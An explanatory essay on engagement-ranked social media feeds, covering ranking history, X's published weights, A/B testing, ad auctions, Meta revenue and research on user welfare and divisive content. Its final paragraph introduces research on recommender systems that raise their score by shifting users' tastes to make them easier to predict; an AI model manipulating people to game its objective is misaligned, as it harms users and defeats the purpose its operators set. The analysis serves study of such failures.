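# Engagement-ranked feeds: when an algorithm's errors earn money for the company that runs it

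## What feed ranking is and who bears its errors

A feed is the scrolling list of posts, videos and adverts that people see when they open Facebook, TikTok or a similar service. Software called a recommender system chooses and orders the items for each user. On the large platforms it does this mainly by predicting engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. The companies that run these platforms earn most of their money from advertising. Cooper and Arnao of the Knight-Georgetown Institute explain that these companies build their feeds around predicted engagement, rather than, say, how well informed people are afterwards, because more attention gives them more to sell to advertisers.

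Critics blame the same feeds for compulsive use and a nastier public conversation. If the critics are even partly right, the company collects the revenue while other people bear much of the harm. Most of the argument over engagement ranking is ultimately about whether that harm ever affects the company too.

### How feeds came to be ranked

The common account that feeds moved from newest-first order to algorithmic ranking is roughly right for Twitter and Instagram. Until 2016, Twitter showed people the posts and retweets of the accounts they followed, with hardly any other selection. Instagram introduced ranking because its users had too many posts to keep up with. By 2016, before the change, they were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, according to company figures that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. When people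 see less than a third of the posts in their feeds, the order largely determines which ones they see.

In its first two years, Facebook was a directory of profile pages, and users went from one to the next to find out what their friends were doing. News Feed replaced that routine in September 2006, and users protested loudly. It never showed everything. Time's *How a controversial feature grew into one of the most influential products* (2015) describes how engineers at first gave each kind of story a number of points by intuition, perhaps five for a photo and one for joining a group, and multiplied that by the number of friends involved. A later formula, EdgeRank, combined the user's closeness to the poster, the type of post and its age. The resulting feed was roughly newest-first, but an older post from a close friend could still appear first.

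Around 2011 Facebook replaced EdgeRank with machine learning that used close to 100,000 weight factors, according to MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead*. Engineers no longer had to guess that people like photos, because the software could estimate from each person's record whether that person did. Meta's public description, *Facebook Feed AI system*, which the company updated in June 2026, says that an AI system has "selected, ranked and delivered" what appears in the feed. The system scores about 500 posts for each user. A newest-first version is still available in a separate tab.

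YouTube first recommended videos by popularity. In 2008 it had one "Trending" page for everybody, and few people watched the videos on it. It then based personal recommendations on clicks, but found in 2011 that a click often led to a video the viewer did not want. It added watch time in 2012 and surveys of viewers later. YouTube reports in its own history of the system that recommendations now account for more viewing than subscriptions or search.

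TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance launched in 2016, did not start with a feed of friends' posts. Its For You feed, where most users spend their time, ranks videos by the viewer's likely interest. TikTok (2023) says that an account's follower count is not a direct factor. This design's success has pressured older platforms to rely less on whom a user follows and more on prediction. In 2023, Narayanan saw Facebook and Instagram as in the middle of that shift.

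### Ranking as delegation

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) defines delegation as giving someone or something else the task of fulfilling one's goals. In feed ranking, the platform company delegates the choice of posts to software. The company sets the objective, which in practice is a ranking score that adds up predicted user actions, with a weight on each.

Lada, Wang and Yan, who were managers at Facebook, wrote in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021) that News Feed ranked more than a thousand posts per user per day for more than two billion people. That is over two trillion posts a day, and the software has about a second to rank each person's share when they open the app.

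Staff monitor the ranking rule and its average results. In 2015 Facebook's engineers were running continual experiments on about 1% of users and making two or three changes to the feed in a typical week. The company also paid people to judge individual stories, including some 30 contract workers in Knoxville, Tennessee, and about 700 other reviewers around the United States. A typical rater scored 60 stories a day. At that pace, all of them together would have covered about 44,000 stories a day, while nearly a billion daily users were each looking at around 300. By these figures, which come from Time, human raters checked roughly one choice in seven million.

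Delegating a task is only useful if whoever receives it has some room to act, but Korinek and Balwit point out that the same room causes trouble when the goal is wrong. Facebook's engineers seem to have deliberately left their algorithm a great deal of room. Narayanan, drawing on leaked internal documents, describes a principle that "the algorithm knows best". If someone proposed ranking job-related posts higher during working hours, he says, the reply would probably be that the system will learn from users' behaviour whether they want this, and that engineers have no business stopping them if they would rather goof off. So when a feed fills with something unpleasant, often nobody decided that it should.

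A *delegation error* is a choice that meets the algorithm's objective but that the people affected would reject on reflection. The engineer who wrote YouTube's history gives a mild example from his own life, when he stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. That evening was a success measured by watch time. A feed that crashes or fills with posts nobody opens has an ordinary malfunction, not a delegation error, because it fails to meet its objective.

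"On reflection" is a demanding standard, and it is harder to apply when a choice affects many people who disagree. Someone who enjoys a false story about an election may still enjoy it after any amount of thought, while their neighbours would want it removed. Korinek and Balwit address a general version of this problem by counting only preferences that a society broadly agrees on. This excludes a lot of contested political material from the definition, probably rightly.

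### Users and people who never signed up

An *external cost* is harm that a decision causes to someone other than the decision-maker. The company decides how to rank the feed, so harm to users and harm to outsiders both count, but they should be assessed separately because only users chose the service. Korinek and Balwit define an externality more narrowly, as a system's effect on people who neither agreed to it nor were compensated. Harm to users may not meet that definition, since they accepted the terms and get a free service.

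How much users have agreed to is debatable. In a 2013 study by Karrie Karahalios of the University of Illinois, 62% of 40 participants did not know that Facebook filtered their feeds. The sample was small and awareness has presumably grown since, but people cannot consent to ranking they have never heard of. Cooper and Arnao argue that people may also stay on a platform whose design they dislike because everyone they know is there. Users therefore have less choice than it appears, but they can still close their accounts, which costs the company some advertising revenue.

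People who don't use a feed can't escape its effects by closing an account. Narayanan distinguishes harms to individuals, such as damage to mental health, from harms to institutions such as journalism, science and public health. These institutions depend on their own ways of sorting good work from bad, which engagement ranking doesn't take into account. A person who has never used social media is still affected by what happens to the local newspaper. Many people are exposed to both kinds of harm, as users of a feed and as citizens of a country where others use it.

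The two kinds of harm also differ in how easily the company can detect them. Platforms judge most changes by A/B test, giving the new version to randomly chosen users and comparing them with the rest. If a change makes people miserable, some may leave, and the test can detect that. But damage to an election affects both groups, as well as people who don't use the platform, so the two groups may not differ. Narayanan thinks A/B tests couldn't measure such harm, even in theory.

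### When a harmful change pays

The *returned share* is the fraction of a harm's cost that comes back to the company through lost users, lost advertisers, penalties or damages. With it one can write down a simple rule. Call the revenue gain from a change G, the total harm H and the returned share r. A company that weighs only money adopts the change if

G > r × H

Suppose a platform adjusts its ranking and earns an extra $10 million, but the change does $15 million of harm. Society as a whole is $5 million worse off. If the company bears a fifth of the harm, it loses $3 million, keeps $7 million and goes ahead. It breaks even if it bears $10 million of the harm, so it adopts the change unless it bears more than two thirds of the total.

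Of the total harm, $6 million might fall on users and $9 million on everyone else. If users notice the harm and can easily leave, they might cost the company a dollar for every dollar of harm they suffer, while outsiders cost it nothing. The returned share would then be 40%, still well short of two thirds. In this case, user discontent alone can't be enough, and something else, perhaps an advertiser boycott or a court, has to supply the rest.

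The break-even share is G divided by H, so it falls as the harm grows relative to the gain. If the same $10 million gain had caused $100 million in harm, any returned share above a tenth would have been enough to stop the change. A modest returned share can therefore block changes whose harm far exceeds the profit, but still let through many whose harm exceeds it only moderately.

This calculation simplifies several things. It counts the company's extra revenue as a gain to society, which overstates the gain if the money merely moved from a rival. It defines H as the harm left after subtracting whatever pleasure users got from the change, but nobody can put a precise monetary value on harms such as lost trust in elections. When the company decides, it can only estimate the returned share, so a fine that might arrive in six years counts for less than its face value. Managers also care about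 things besides money. The rule is therefore a baseline, and a company's departures from it are evidence of what the company wants.

### Whose error is it?

People who call a feed's choices errors may mean that engagement was a poor measure of what the company wanted. Or they may mean that the system does what the company wants, and its choices are errors only from the point of view of users or bystanders.

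Korinek and Balwit use one story to illustrate failures of both direct and social alignment. A man called Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and political polarisation rises. In one version, he is dismayed. They class this as a failure of direct alignment, meaning that the system does not serve its operator's own goals, because Mark specified his goal too narrowly. In the other version, he learns of the polarisation and does not change course. They class this as a failure of social alignment, because the system serves Mark well but harms everyone else. The software is the same in both versions and only Mark's response differs, so an honest mistake can become a conflict of interest without any change to the code.

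Korinek had earlier applied this distinction to Facebook in Brookings' *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg began a campaign to promote COVID-19 vaccines, but the platform became a source of rampant misinformation. Zuckerberg had wanted the opposite, so this looks like a real loss of control. Korinek attributes most of the other problems in the Facebook Files, the internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on later that year, to the company putting engagement ahead of the common good.

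The companies describe their aims in a way that suggests the errors come from using engagement as a poor stand-in for what users value. Lada and colleagues give Facebook's objective as "long-term value" for people, which the company checks by asking users whether a post was worth their time. By that standard, every hour a user regrets is an error for the company too. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, also treats the problem as unintended, because the systems perform as designed but the behaviour they predict is an unreliable guide to what people value. Cooper and Arnao start from the advertising business, which sells attention, and see the problem as much less accidental. Narayanan takes a position in between. He attributes the companies' reluctance to fix known faults partly to lost profit and the rest to testing methods that cannot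 detect slow or collective harm.

Better measurement should help if engagement is a poor stand-in for what the company wants, and the company then has its own reasons to pay for it. But if the company is already getting what it wants, a better survey will only describe the harm more exactly, and the remedy has to be making the company bear a larger share of that harm.

Telling the two apart requires looking at what a company does after it learns of a harm. YouTube's switch to watch time is fair evidence for the poor stand-in explanation, because views dropped by 20% at once and the company kept the change. But the episode does not prove that YouTube would give up money, since fewer views need not mean less revenue, and longer viewing may well have suited advertisers better than a string of disappointed clicks. YouTube's later demotion of tabloid-style videos is weaker evidence, because watch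 time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, and a fix that pays for itself would appeal to either sort of company.

The most informative cases are those where the fix would keep reducing revenue. Useful evidence would be dated internal records showing that managers accepted the finding of harm, had a workable remedy and knew roughly how much revenue it would lose. A company that adopted the remedy anyway was probably using engagement as a poor stand-in for what it wanted, while one that shelved it was probably getting what it wanted. The records matter because managers who honestly doubted the finding might also shelve the remedy, and outsiders could not easily tell the difference. If a company left the remedy unused for years and adopted it the month after a newspaper exposé, the most likely explanation is that a larger share of the harm had started to fall on the company.

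## How a feed is ranked and how attention becomes revenue

When someone opens a feed, the platform's software gathers posts they might see and predicts how they would react to each one. It combines the predictions for each post into a score, sorts the posts by score, drops or moves some, and adds adverts. The person's reactions then become training data for later predictions.

The best-documented example is X, known as Twitter until 2023. The company published parts of its ranking code in March 2023 and has released newer versions since, most recently in August 2026. The releases have large gaps. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the 2025 version backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where working code depended on something X had left out. Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes. Still, Narayanan finds that platforms' algorithms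 have far more similarities than differences, so the outline of X's system is a fair guide to the others.

### Gathering candidates

A platform holds too many posts to score every one for every user in the second or so available, so a fast first step picks out a small set of candidates. This step can be crude because it only has to find posts worth scoring, not rank them. According to Meta, for posts from a user's own connections, Facebook starts with everything new from their friends, Pages and groups and leaves out content flagged for breaking its rules.

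X draws posts from a wider range of accounts. In 2023 it assembled about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026). The 2025 code gathers about 1,700 and can use about 35 sources to find posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It discards posts more than 48 hours old, duplicates, and posts the user has already seen.

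A post that isn't selected at this first step can't appear, however well it would have scored. Admitting strangers' posts lets the later steps look for the most engaging posts on the whole platform, instead of only among what, say, a user's 200 friends wrote that day.

### Predicting reactions

For each candidate post, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. It bases these estimates mainly on how similar people reacted to similar posts. Two people count as similar largely because they have engaged with the same posts. For a new post, the model has to rely on topic, language and other content until people have reacted to it and their behaviour becomes a better guide.

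Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, and skips half the videos, leaves a record of how they responded to more than half a million videos. Yet the algorithms are poor at predicting whether a person will engage with any single post. On most platforms, he reports, people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and even on TikTok the figure was only a little over 5%. The algorithms are better at predicting what will appeal to large numbers of people or to a particular niche. A ranking change can therefore shift what millions of people see on average, even though most predictions about individual posts are wrong.

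A company could in principle train its software to predict advertising revenue or long-term satisfaction directly. But Narayanan explains that neither can be traced to a single post on a given day, whereas engagement provides feedback on every post within seconds.

### From predictions to a ranking score

The software now has several probabilities for each post and needs a single number to sort by. The usual solution is a weighted sum:

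ranking score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

X's feed works this way, and Facebook has used a version of the formula since 2018. YouTube ranks videos by expected watch time, so a 10% chance that someone will watch for 20 minutes counts as two minutes.

The following example uses invented numbers. Post A might be a holiday photo that many people would like and few would discuss. Post B might be a complaint about parking. In the last column, a like has a weight of 1, a comment 15 and a share 30.

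| | Like | Comment | Share | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 1, 15, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.115 | 0.40 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.110 | 1.39 |

With equal weights, the photo narrowly comes first. With the second set, the parking complaint wins easily, scoring 0.04 × 1 + 0.05 × 15 + 0.02 × 30 = 1.39, even though the posts and the user are the same. Much smaller weights would also flip the order. If a like stays at 1 and comments and shares have the same weight, the complaint moves ahead once that weight passes about 1.1.

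The probabilities are forecasts that engineers can check against what users go on to do. But data cannot establish that a comment is worth 15 likes, so someone at the company has to choose the weights, and that choice sets what the software optimizes for.

Adding the terms together is also a choice. It lets one kind of reaction make up for the absence of another, so a post that nobody is likely to discuss can still rank first if enough people are likely to tap "like". Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility. A platform could instead require a post to reach some minimum on one kind of reaction before the others count in full.

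### The weights X has published

Narayanan writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that Twitter's 2023 release was the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula. Engineers adjusted the formula's weights so often that they kept them separate from the code, and by the time he wrote, the company had already changed the published file once. The 2025 code named 30 weights but set every one to zero by default, with the real values stored elsewhere. Slashdot reported that the August 2026 release supplied values again.

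| Predicted action | 2023 weight | August 2026 weight (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Open the author's profile and like or reply to a post | 12 | – |
| Open the conversation and like or reply | 11 | – |
| Open the conversation and stay two minutes | 10 | – |
| Copy the post's link | – | 20 |
| Quote the post, or share it by direct message | – | 5 |
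| Follow the author | – | 4 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Watch at least half of a video | 0.005 | – |
| Block | – | −31 |
| Tap "not interested" | – | −43 |
| Mute | – | −59 |
| Report | – | −234 |

The 2023 figures come from one Social Media Today article and the later ones from another, which relays a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code. A dash means only that the article gives no weight for that action. Twitter's 2023 formula, for example, did penalise negative feedback, with a weight that Narayanan described as high.

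The large cut in the reply weight may have little effect on the order of posts. If a comment counts as a reply and a share as a repost, the invented posts score 0.19 and 0.715 with the 2023 weights, and 0.105 and 0.29 with the 2026 weights. The parking complaint ranks higher both times. Li and Gao found a similar result on a larger scale when they rebuilt the 2023 algorithm and ran it on posts about the 2024 US election. Switching to the new weights left the order almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.995 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean no change. They tested a reconstruction on political posts rather than X's live feed, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a large change in a weight will change the ranking much.

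The single figure for replies also leaves out an exception. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, describes a bonus for original posts when the poster and the viewer follow each other. The bonus can raise the reply weight from 5 to 20, which is higher than it was in 2023. If that reading is right, X now rewards posts less for drawing replies from strangers and more for drawing replies from friends.

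JOPR explains that the formula multiplies each action's weight by the chance that this particular viewer will take that action. Suppose the viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a one in 10,000 chance of reporting it. With weights of 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts 0.0234, so the two nearly cancel out. Reports are so rare that a small weight on them would have no practical effect. After the release, many people repeated the mistaken claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which comes from dividing 234 by 0.5. That calculation would only work if the formula counted the likes and reports a post has received.

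Since 2023, X has added viewing time to its ranking formula, so a person can now raise a post's score just by looking at it. Narayanan was pleased that Twitter's original formula seemed to ignore how long people paused over a post while scrolling, because people stare at trashy content that they would never choose to share. According to JOPR, the August 2026 code gives each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004. Five seconds would add 0.02, as much as a 4% chance of a like, though the true effect depends on how X scales the prediction.

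### Adjustments, filters and retraining

If X sorted posts by raw score, someone who often replies to one friend would see that friend's last eight posts in a row. According to JOPR, X therefore reduces the score of each further post by the same author, so that the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, and none less than 25%. Posts by strangers also lose a quarter of their score. The 2025 code cuts the score of replies by a quarter by default, so a stranger's reply keeps about 56% of its original score.

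Filters then remove some posts. The 2025 code includes optional filters for posts that Grok, X's language model, has labelled as spam, gore, adult content or violence. Bekavac and Mayer could read the rule that removes posts labelled as spam but could not find out what Grok counts as spam. JOPR reports that the 2026 version selects 50 posts to show 35, which leaves spares in case later checks remove some.

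These multipliers don't translate directly into audience size, because people pass posts on to one another. In a simulation by Narayanan, a 10% cut in the chance that users would see a post made almost no difference to its total reach, but a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. The exact figures depend on his simulated network, but they show why nobody can work out from a published weight how many extra people will see a given kind of post.

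The user's likes, replies and skips go back into the training data. People pay more attention to whatever is at the top, so a click on the first post is weaker evidence of interest than a click on the tenth. The system also has to show people unfamiliar material, since it gets no evidence that someone enjoys woodworking videos if it never shows them one. To do this, the 2026 code can lift one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth place in the feed.

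People who write posts adapt as well. Soon after X released its weights, Social Media Today advised brands seeking a bigger audience to aim for posts that people will re-share. If enough brands take that advice, the feed has a different mix of posts to rank, and engineers train the next model on reactions to that mix. A feed can therefore change a lot even if its formula stays the same.

### How A/B tests select what survives

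The ranking model optimizes its score, and employees decide which version of the model to keep. To choose, they need launch criteria, which specify the measurements that must rise in an A/B test and those that must not fall.

If a company judges changes to its feed mainly by time spent, it keeps the ones that raise it and drops the rest. Suppose it launches two changes a week, roughly Facebook's pace in 2015, and each raises time spent by 0.2%. After a year, people would be spending about 23% more time on the service, even though nobody had approved an increase of that size and each change was too small to prompt much argument.

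The employees don't need to know why a change works, either. An engineer might adjust how the model treats long comment threads and find that people stay longer. The new version may be finding better conversations or more fights, but the test records extra minutes either way. The company becomes part of the optimiser because it keeps whatever raises the number. Replacing the machine-learning model with simple hand-written rules wouldn't remove this pressure if staff still chose the rules by the same test.

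A company can add safeguards to its criteria, such as rejecting any change that increases reports or lowers survey ratings. These safeguards don't help with the slow harms that ordinary tests miss. A long-run holdout, which withholds the change from some users for months, is more likely to catch them, but it costs more because the company gives up the expected gain from those users.

Test results also vary by chance, so a company that launches the changes with the best results will launch some that did well only by luck. Adding up the measured gains from a year of launches therefore tends to overstate the true improvement.

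Experiments make a feed harder for outsiders to study. Bekavac and Mayer note that X's live settings can differ between experiment groups. Two people may therefore see feeds ranked with different weights on the same day. Bekavac and Mayer argue that X should publish the values it uses in its experiments, including the ranking weights.

### Advert slots and the auction

The platform places adverts between posts, so it can sell more advert slots when users scroll further. It can also place adverts closer together, but this makes the service less pleasant and may drive people away. Longer visits let it sell more adverts without crowding the feed.

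An automated auction usually decides which advert fills a slot. Many advertisers want to pay for a result such as a click, so the software calculates what each bid is worth for a single showing, or impression, by multiplying the bid by the predicted chance of a click. Suppose a shoe shop offers $2 a click and the user has a 1% chance of clicking. The impression is worth 2 cents to the shop. A bank offers $5 a click, but the chance of a click is only 0.3%, so its bid is worth 1.5 cents. The shoe shop wins despite offering less per click. Real auctions also adjust for factors such as the quality of the advert, and the final price depends on the auction's rules and the competing bids.

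Better predictions can raise revenue even if nobody spends more time in the app. If the software finds a user with a 1.5% chance of clicking on the shoes, the same $2 bid is worth 3 cents.

Adverts are open to the same kind of delegation error as posts. Narayanan's example is adverts showing earwax or toenail fungus. Clicks on adverts are so rare that if one person in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the system counts the advert as a success. It does not record the disgust of the other 999. Narayanan thinks these adverts are much more likely to have spread through this sort of optimisation than because anyone set out to disgust people.

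Advertisers also care which posts appear beside their adverts. According to JOPR, X's 2026 code sorts ranked posts by whether they are safe for brands and places adverts only among the safe ones. An ugly argument may therefore have no advert beside it, but it can still earn money indirectly if it keeps someone scrolling until the next advert slot.

X can also make money from ranking by charging the people who post. It sells its blue checkmark as part of a subscription, and the 2023 code multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 version no longer applies these boosts. The model still takes an author's subscription status into account, but the published code doesn't show how much it matters or whether it helps.

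### What Meta's revenue figures can and can't show

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took in $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier (Meta, 2026). Advertising supplied $63.06 billion of this, or nearly 98% (EconoTimes, 2026). Operating profit still fell 37% to $13 billion. Legal settlements and AI spending weighed on profit that quarter (Gerut, 2026).

If a ranking change increased the number of adverts shown by 0.1% and prices held steady, Meta would earn about $63 million more each quarter. This is the gain, G, in the earlier rule for when a harmful change is profitable. With the 40% returned share from the same example, a company that weighed only money would keep the change unless it did nearly $160 million of harm a quarter.

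Ranking's share of Meta's actual growth is much harder to determine. The company showed 10% more adverts than a year before and charged 14% more for each on average. Together, these increases amount to 25.4% (1.10 × 1.14 = 1.254), nearly all of the 26% rise in advertising revenue. Price contributed somewhat more than volume.

The 10% rise in volume could have come from more people using the apps, longer visits or more adverts per minute. MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026) reports that Meta was adding users during the quarter. If the number of users rose by 6%, each person saw about 4% more adverts, and if it rose by 2%, about 8% more. That increase per person could reflect either longer visits or a more crowded feed.

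The price increase is just as ambiguous. It might come from better advert targeting, which is separate from how the feed orders posts. Advertisers may also have had more money to spend. More time in the feed could push prices down, because the extra advert slots would go to advertisers who were not willing to pay the earlier price.

Technology companies sometimes tell investors that better recommendations raised time spent by some percentage. If the number comes from an A/B test, it is better evidence of the effect of ranking than a revenue total, because user growth and the state of the economy affect both test groups alike. But 5% more time on Facebook may not bring Meta 5% more revenue, because some of those minutes may come from Instagram, which Meta also owns, and the extra advert slots may sell for less. A more convincing test would withhold a year's ranking improvements from a random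 group of users, keep the advert software the same for everyone, and compare what the company earned from each group across all its apps.

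## Why predicted engagement differs from what users want

Companies that rank by engagement have a serious argument that people's choices show what they value. Nobody forces people to open a feed, and they decide for themselves what to read, skip or share. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, explain that economists usually trust this kind of evidence, called revealed preference, more than stated preference, which is what people say they want. Survey answers may not predict behaviour, and respondents may say what they think the researcher hopes to hear. For example, someone who asks for documentaries but watches football highlights every evening may prefer football.

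Behaviour on real platforms partly supports this argument. In Twitter's internal experiments, people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed than with newest-first order. Research on YouTube found that many viewers of politically extreme channels arrived through outside links and subscriptions, which suggests that they sought out those channels, although critics had long blamed the site's recommendations.

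A click is limited evidence of what a user wants. It shows that they preferred the post to whatever else was on the screen at that moment, but not that they preferred another half hour of scrolling to going to bed.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the chips might conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

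Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two decision-makers. The reflective self gets an average value v from each post and gives up W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each post, it still wants more with probability q, which they call the *span* of the content. Otherwise, it gets nothing from further posts during that visit.

The impulsive self reacts only to the post in front of it. With probability p, called the content's *moreishness*, the post appeals to the impulsive self and the user automatically moves on to the next one. The reflective self can close the app only when a post doesn't appeal to the impulsive self.

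A visit therefore has two stages. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. This stage lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each post is worth v − W. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the user may be stuck. The chance of at least one unwanted post is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, which adds up to an average of p/(1 − p) unwanted posts. Each costs the user W. Putting the stages together gives

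expected posts = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. If expected welfare is negative, the user stays away, and engagement and welfare are both zero.

The following cases use invented numbers, with W set to 1.

| Feed | Value v | Span q | Moreishness p | Expected posts | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
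| Starting point | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Better posts | 2.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 21 |
| More moreish posts | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Even more moreish posts | 2 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Somewhat moreish and more enjoyable | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 11 |
| Very moreish and more enjoyable | 2.36 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 4.6 |
| Long-winded posts | 1.4 | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 8 |

Making posts better and making them more moreish both roughly double engagement. In an A/B test that counted only posts viewed, the two changes would look almost equally successful, even though better posts double the user's welfare and more moreish ones cut it by 90%.

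If moreishness rises further, to 0.95, an average visit would run to 29 posts and leave the user 9 units worse off. The reflective self foresees this and stops opening the app, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero welfare. The company would see visits get steadily longer until the user suddenly left.

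Posts that are hard to put down are often more enjoyable too, so moreishness isn't always bad. In the two mixed cases, value rises by 0.4 for each unit of moreishness. Welfare climbs from 10 to a peak of 11 and then falls, while engagement keeps growing until p reaches about 0.93. A company that kept making the same kind of change would therefore help its users at first and later harm them.

The long-winded feed leaves the user worse off even when impulse plays no part. It resembles a series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. The user stays because the job takes longer, and ends up with 8 units of value instead of 10. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best available one, it must either be more moreish or have both a longer span and a lower value.

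They also show that engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose p never exceeds 0.1 and every type of content has a value between 1.95 and 2.05. By their formula, someone who would view ten posts on the feed that is best for them loses at most about 1.2 units when the company maximises engagement instead.

### A failure that needs no greed

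The company in this model wants to maximise its users' welfare, and Kleinberg and colleagues call it altruistic in an earlier version of the paper. But it can observe only users' behaviour, so it assumes that longer visits mean happier users. A browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed on the user's behalf would make the same mistake if it had only the same data, so better measurement would help.

The company can do some of that measurement fairly easily. If visits grow longer while fewer people open the app, the extra engagement probably comes from moreishness. The company could also insert a reminder to take a break. People who still want to read will carry on, but many of those who were stuck will leave, so a burst of departures after each reminder suggests the same problem. Surveys, which some companies already use in ranking, can help too.

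Kleinberg and colleagues' model treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, a value judgement that not everyone will accept. The impulsive self's enjoyment counts only if the reflective self shares it. This seems right for someone who regrets every late night, but it is harder to defend for someone who plans to read an educational article, watches an hour of comedy instead and is content the next day.

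The model also assumes that people accurately predict their own weakness. Someone who underestimates how long they will get stuck could keep opening an app that makes them worse off, and the company would not have the warning it would get if they left. Finding out how much people overuse feeds in practice requires evidence from outside the model.

Risco and Lleonart-Anguix (2024), in *Feed for Good?*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, too, scrolling is automatic, and the chance of reading one more post depends on how pleasant the last one was. But users also want to learn something, such as whether to get vaccinated. Agreement is pleasant, so a platform that maximises engagement shows people more posts by like-minded users than they would choose themselves. As the platform grows, it can fill each feed with posts by people whose views nearly match the reader's, and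 the reader then learns almost nothing. In their model, showing the newest posts first generally doesn't fix this well enough. They also quote other economists who think users do benefit from algorithmic curation.

### What Twitter users thought of their own feeds

To test these ideas on a real feed, Milli and colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 about tweets the algorithm had picked for them. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their ranked feed, hiding them from view while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

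Both sets partly reflect whom the person follows, so comparing them helps separate the algorithm's effect from that choice. The table shows the difference between the ranked and newest-first feeds in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings varied in the newest-first feed. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Participants' ratings | Ranked feed compared with newest-first |
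|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
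| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The last two rows are the most direct evidence on revealed preference. Overall, people liked the ranked feed's choices slightly better than the newest tweets, so engagement carries some information about what they want. But 0.06 is a small gain for so much prediction, and for political tweets the ranked feed did worse than showing the latest ones. If people had wanted angrier politics but lacked a way to ask for it, they should have rated the ranked feed's political tweets higher.

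The researchers had expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because they thought a pleasant feed would bring people back. Readers did report feeling happier, but they also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person. They scored each of the roughly 20 tweets 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person did not want to see them, and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, and more happiness.

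However, the improvement was one-sided. Partisanship fell, almost entirely because tweets from the reader's political opponents disappeared. Hostility fell because people rejected attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings towards the two sides did not differ significantly from those the engagement feed produced. People may, on reflection, want a feed that favours their side, and a company that gave it to them would satisfy users but do some harm to public debate.

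Ranking by stated preference may not show people more of their own side in every setting. Agan and colleagues, cited by Milli and colleagues, found that it reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group on Facebook. People may favour their own political side more deliberately than their own racial or religious group. On Twitter, Milli and colleagues made a small adjustment, breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. This made the feed much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

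The stated-preference feed was exploratory and had only about 20 tweets to choose from, around half of which the engagement algorithm had selected. Civil tweets from political opponents may have been scarce in that pool. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users. The comparison with newest-first order is stronger evidence, but it covers only one moment and can't show how either feed would affect people over months.

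### Feeds that change their users' tastes

Everything so far treats people's tastes as fixed. But a system scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) was among the first papers to study the second possibility in experiments.

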